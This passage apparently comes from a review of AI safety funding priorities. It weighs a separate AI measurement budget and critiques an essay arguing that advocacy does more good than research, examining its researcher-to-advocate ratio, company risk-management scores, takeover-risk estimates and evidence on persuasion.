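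The chief executive also proposes treating "AI measurement" as a separate funding area, alongside AI governance and technical safety. A good argument for this is that regulators, companies and researchers can all use the same measurements, and no single user has much reason to pay for them. But a separate budget could protect forecasting from comparison with other ways of reducing risk. One commenter wanted the institute to compete for money with all other AI safety work, and the chief executive broadly accepted that comparison. A measurement budget would be easier to defend if funders reviewed it against those alternatives every few years.

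### Advocacy as the bottleneck

Some people think the field has enough research of every kind. *The bottleneck is political will not research* (2026) argues that extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research, and that the field should judge its work by "minds moved". In 2023, industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. The essay's writer discloses running a think tank that does this kind of advocacy.

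The essay relies on an estimate from the director of an American advocacy group, who counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. The director sorted people mainly by the job titles on websites and LinkedIn, so a policy analyst who often briefs legislators would count as a researcher. The count leaves out Epoch AI's 22 staff and the director's own ten, who expected to lose their jobs because most of the large funders had turned the group down. Adding Epoch's staff as researchers and the director's staff as advocates would lower the ratio only to 3.4. The list of names is private, but someone else could compile a similar one in a few hours.

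The director argues that this ratio is too high by comparing researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can help a thousand carpenters, but five surveyors are wasted on one carpenter. The ratio alone doesn't prove that there are too many researchers, though. If 1% more researchers would do as much good as 1% more advocates, one extra advocate would be worth 3.6 extra researchers, because one person is a larger share of the smaller group. But if 1% more researchers would do 3.6 times as much good, the present ratio is exactly right. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality. The analogy is also imperfect because a survey is useful on only one site, while advocates anywhere can use the same research for years.

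A better argument for advocacy is that AI companies don't follow known good practices. The best company scored 35% in SaferAI's risk management ratings. A company that copied the best practices of every other company would have scored 59%. Persuasion or regulation could therefore achieve a lot without new research. But the remaining 41 points would require practices that no rated company had adopted, and some of those may still need to be developed.

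When a commenter doubted that existing practices were good enough, the essayist replied that no one could find out until companies adopted them, because safety tests and incident reports produce data. Casper and colleagues make the same argument for process rules, so advocates and researchers agree on this point.

The essay also used a researcher's tentative estimate that, given the political will, a strong international agreement would cut the risk of AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. The researcher then commented that the reduction now looked significantly smaller, and the writer changed the 7% to 19%, which lowered the proportional reduction from 84% to 58%. Even a 58% reduction would be a strong reason for advocacy, but the researcher's correction mattered.

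There isn't much evidence that advocacy works, either. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to roughly the 53rd. The writer concludes that advocates have to repeat their message many times and through many people. A sceptical funder could equally conclude that persuasion is expensive. Neither inference is safe, because a minister's adviser may respond differently from a voter.

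Advocacy also risks persuading people of the wrong thing. Advocates can make an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, and experienced people in AI governance have disagreed even about whether some popular goals would help or harm. The essay partly concedes this risk by calling for research that could prove it wrong.

Judging work by how many minds it changes would bring back the problem of studying what is easy to count. The essay cites a tracker showing that about 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. AI also became far more capable and more prominent in the news over the same period, so the count doesn't show how much of the change is due to advocates. The count would also rise if a legislator began to discuss loss of control but voted as before.
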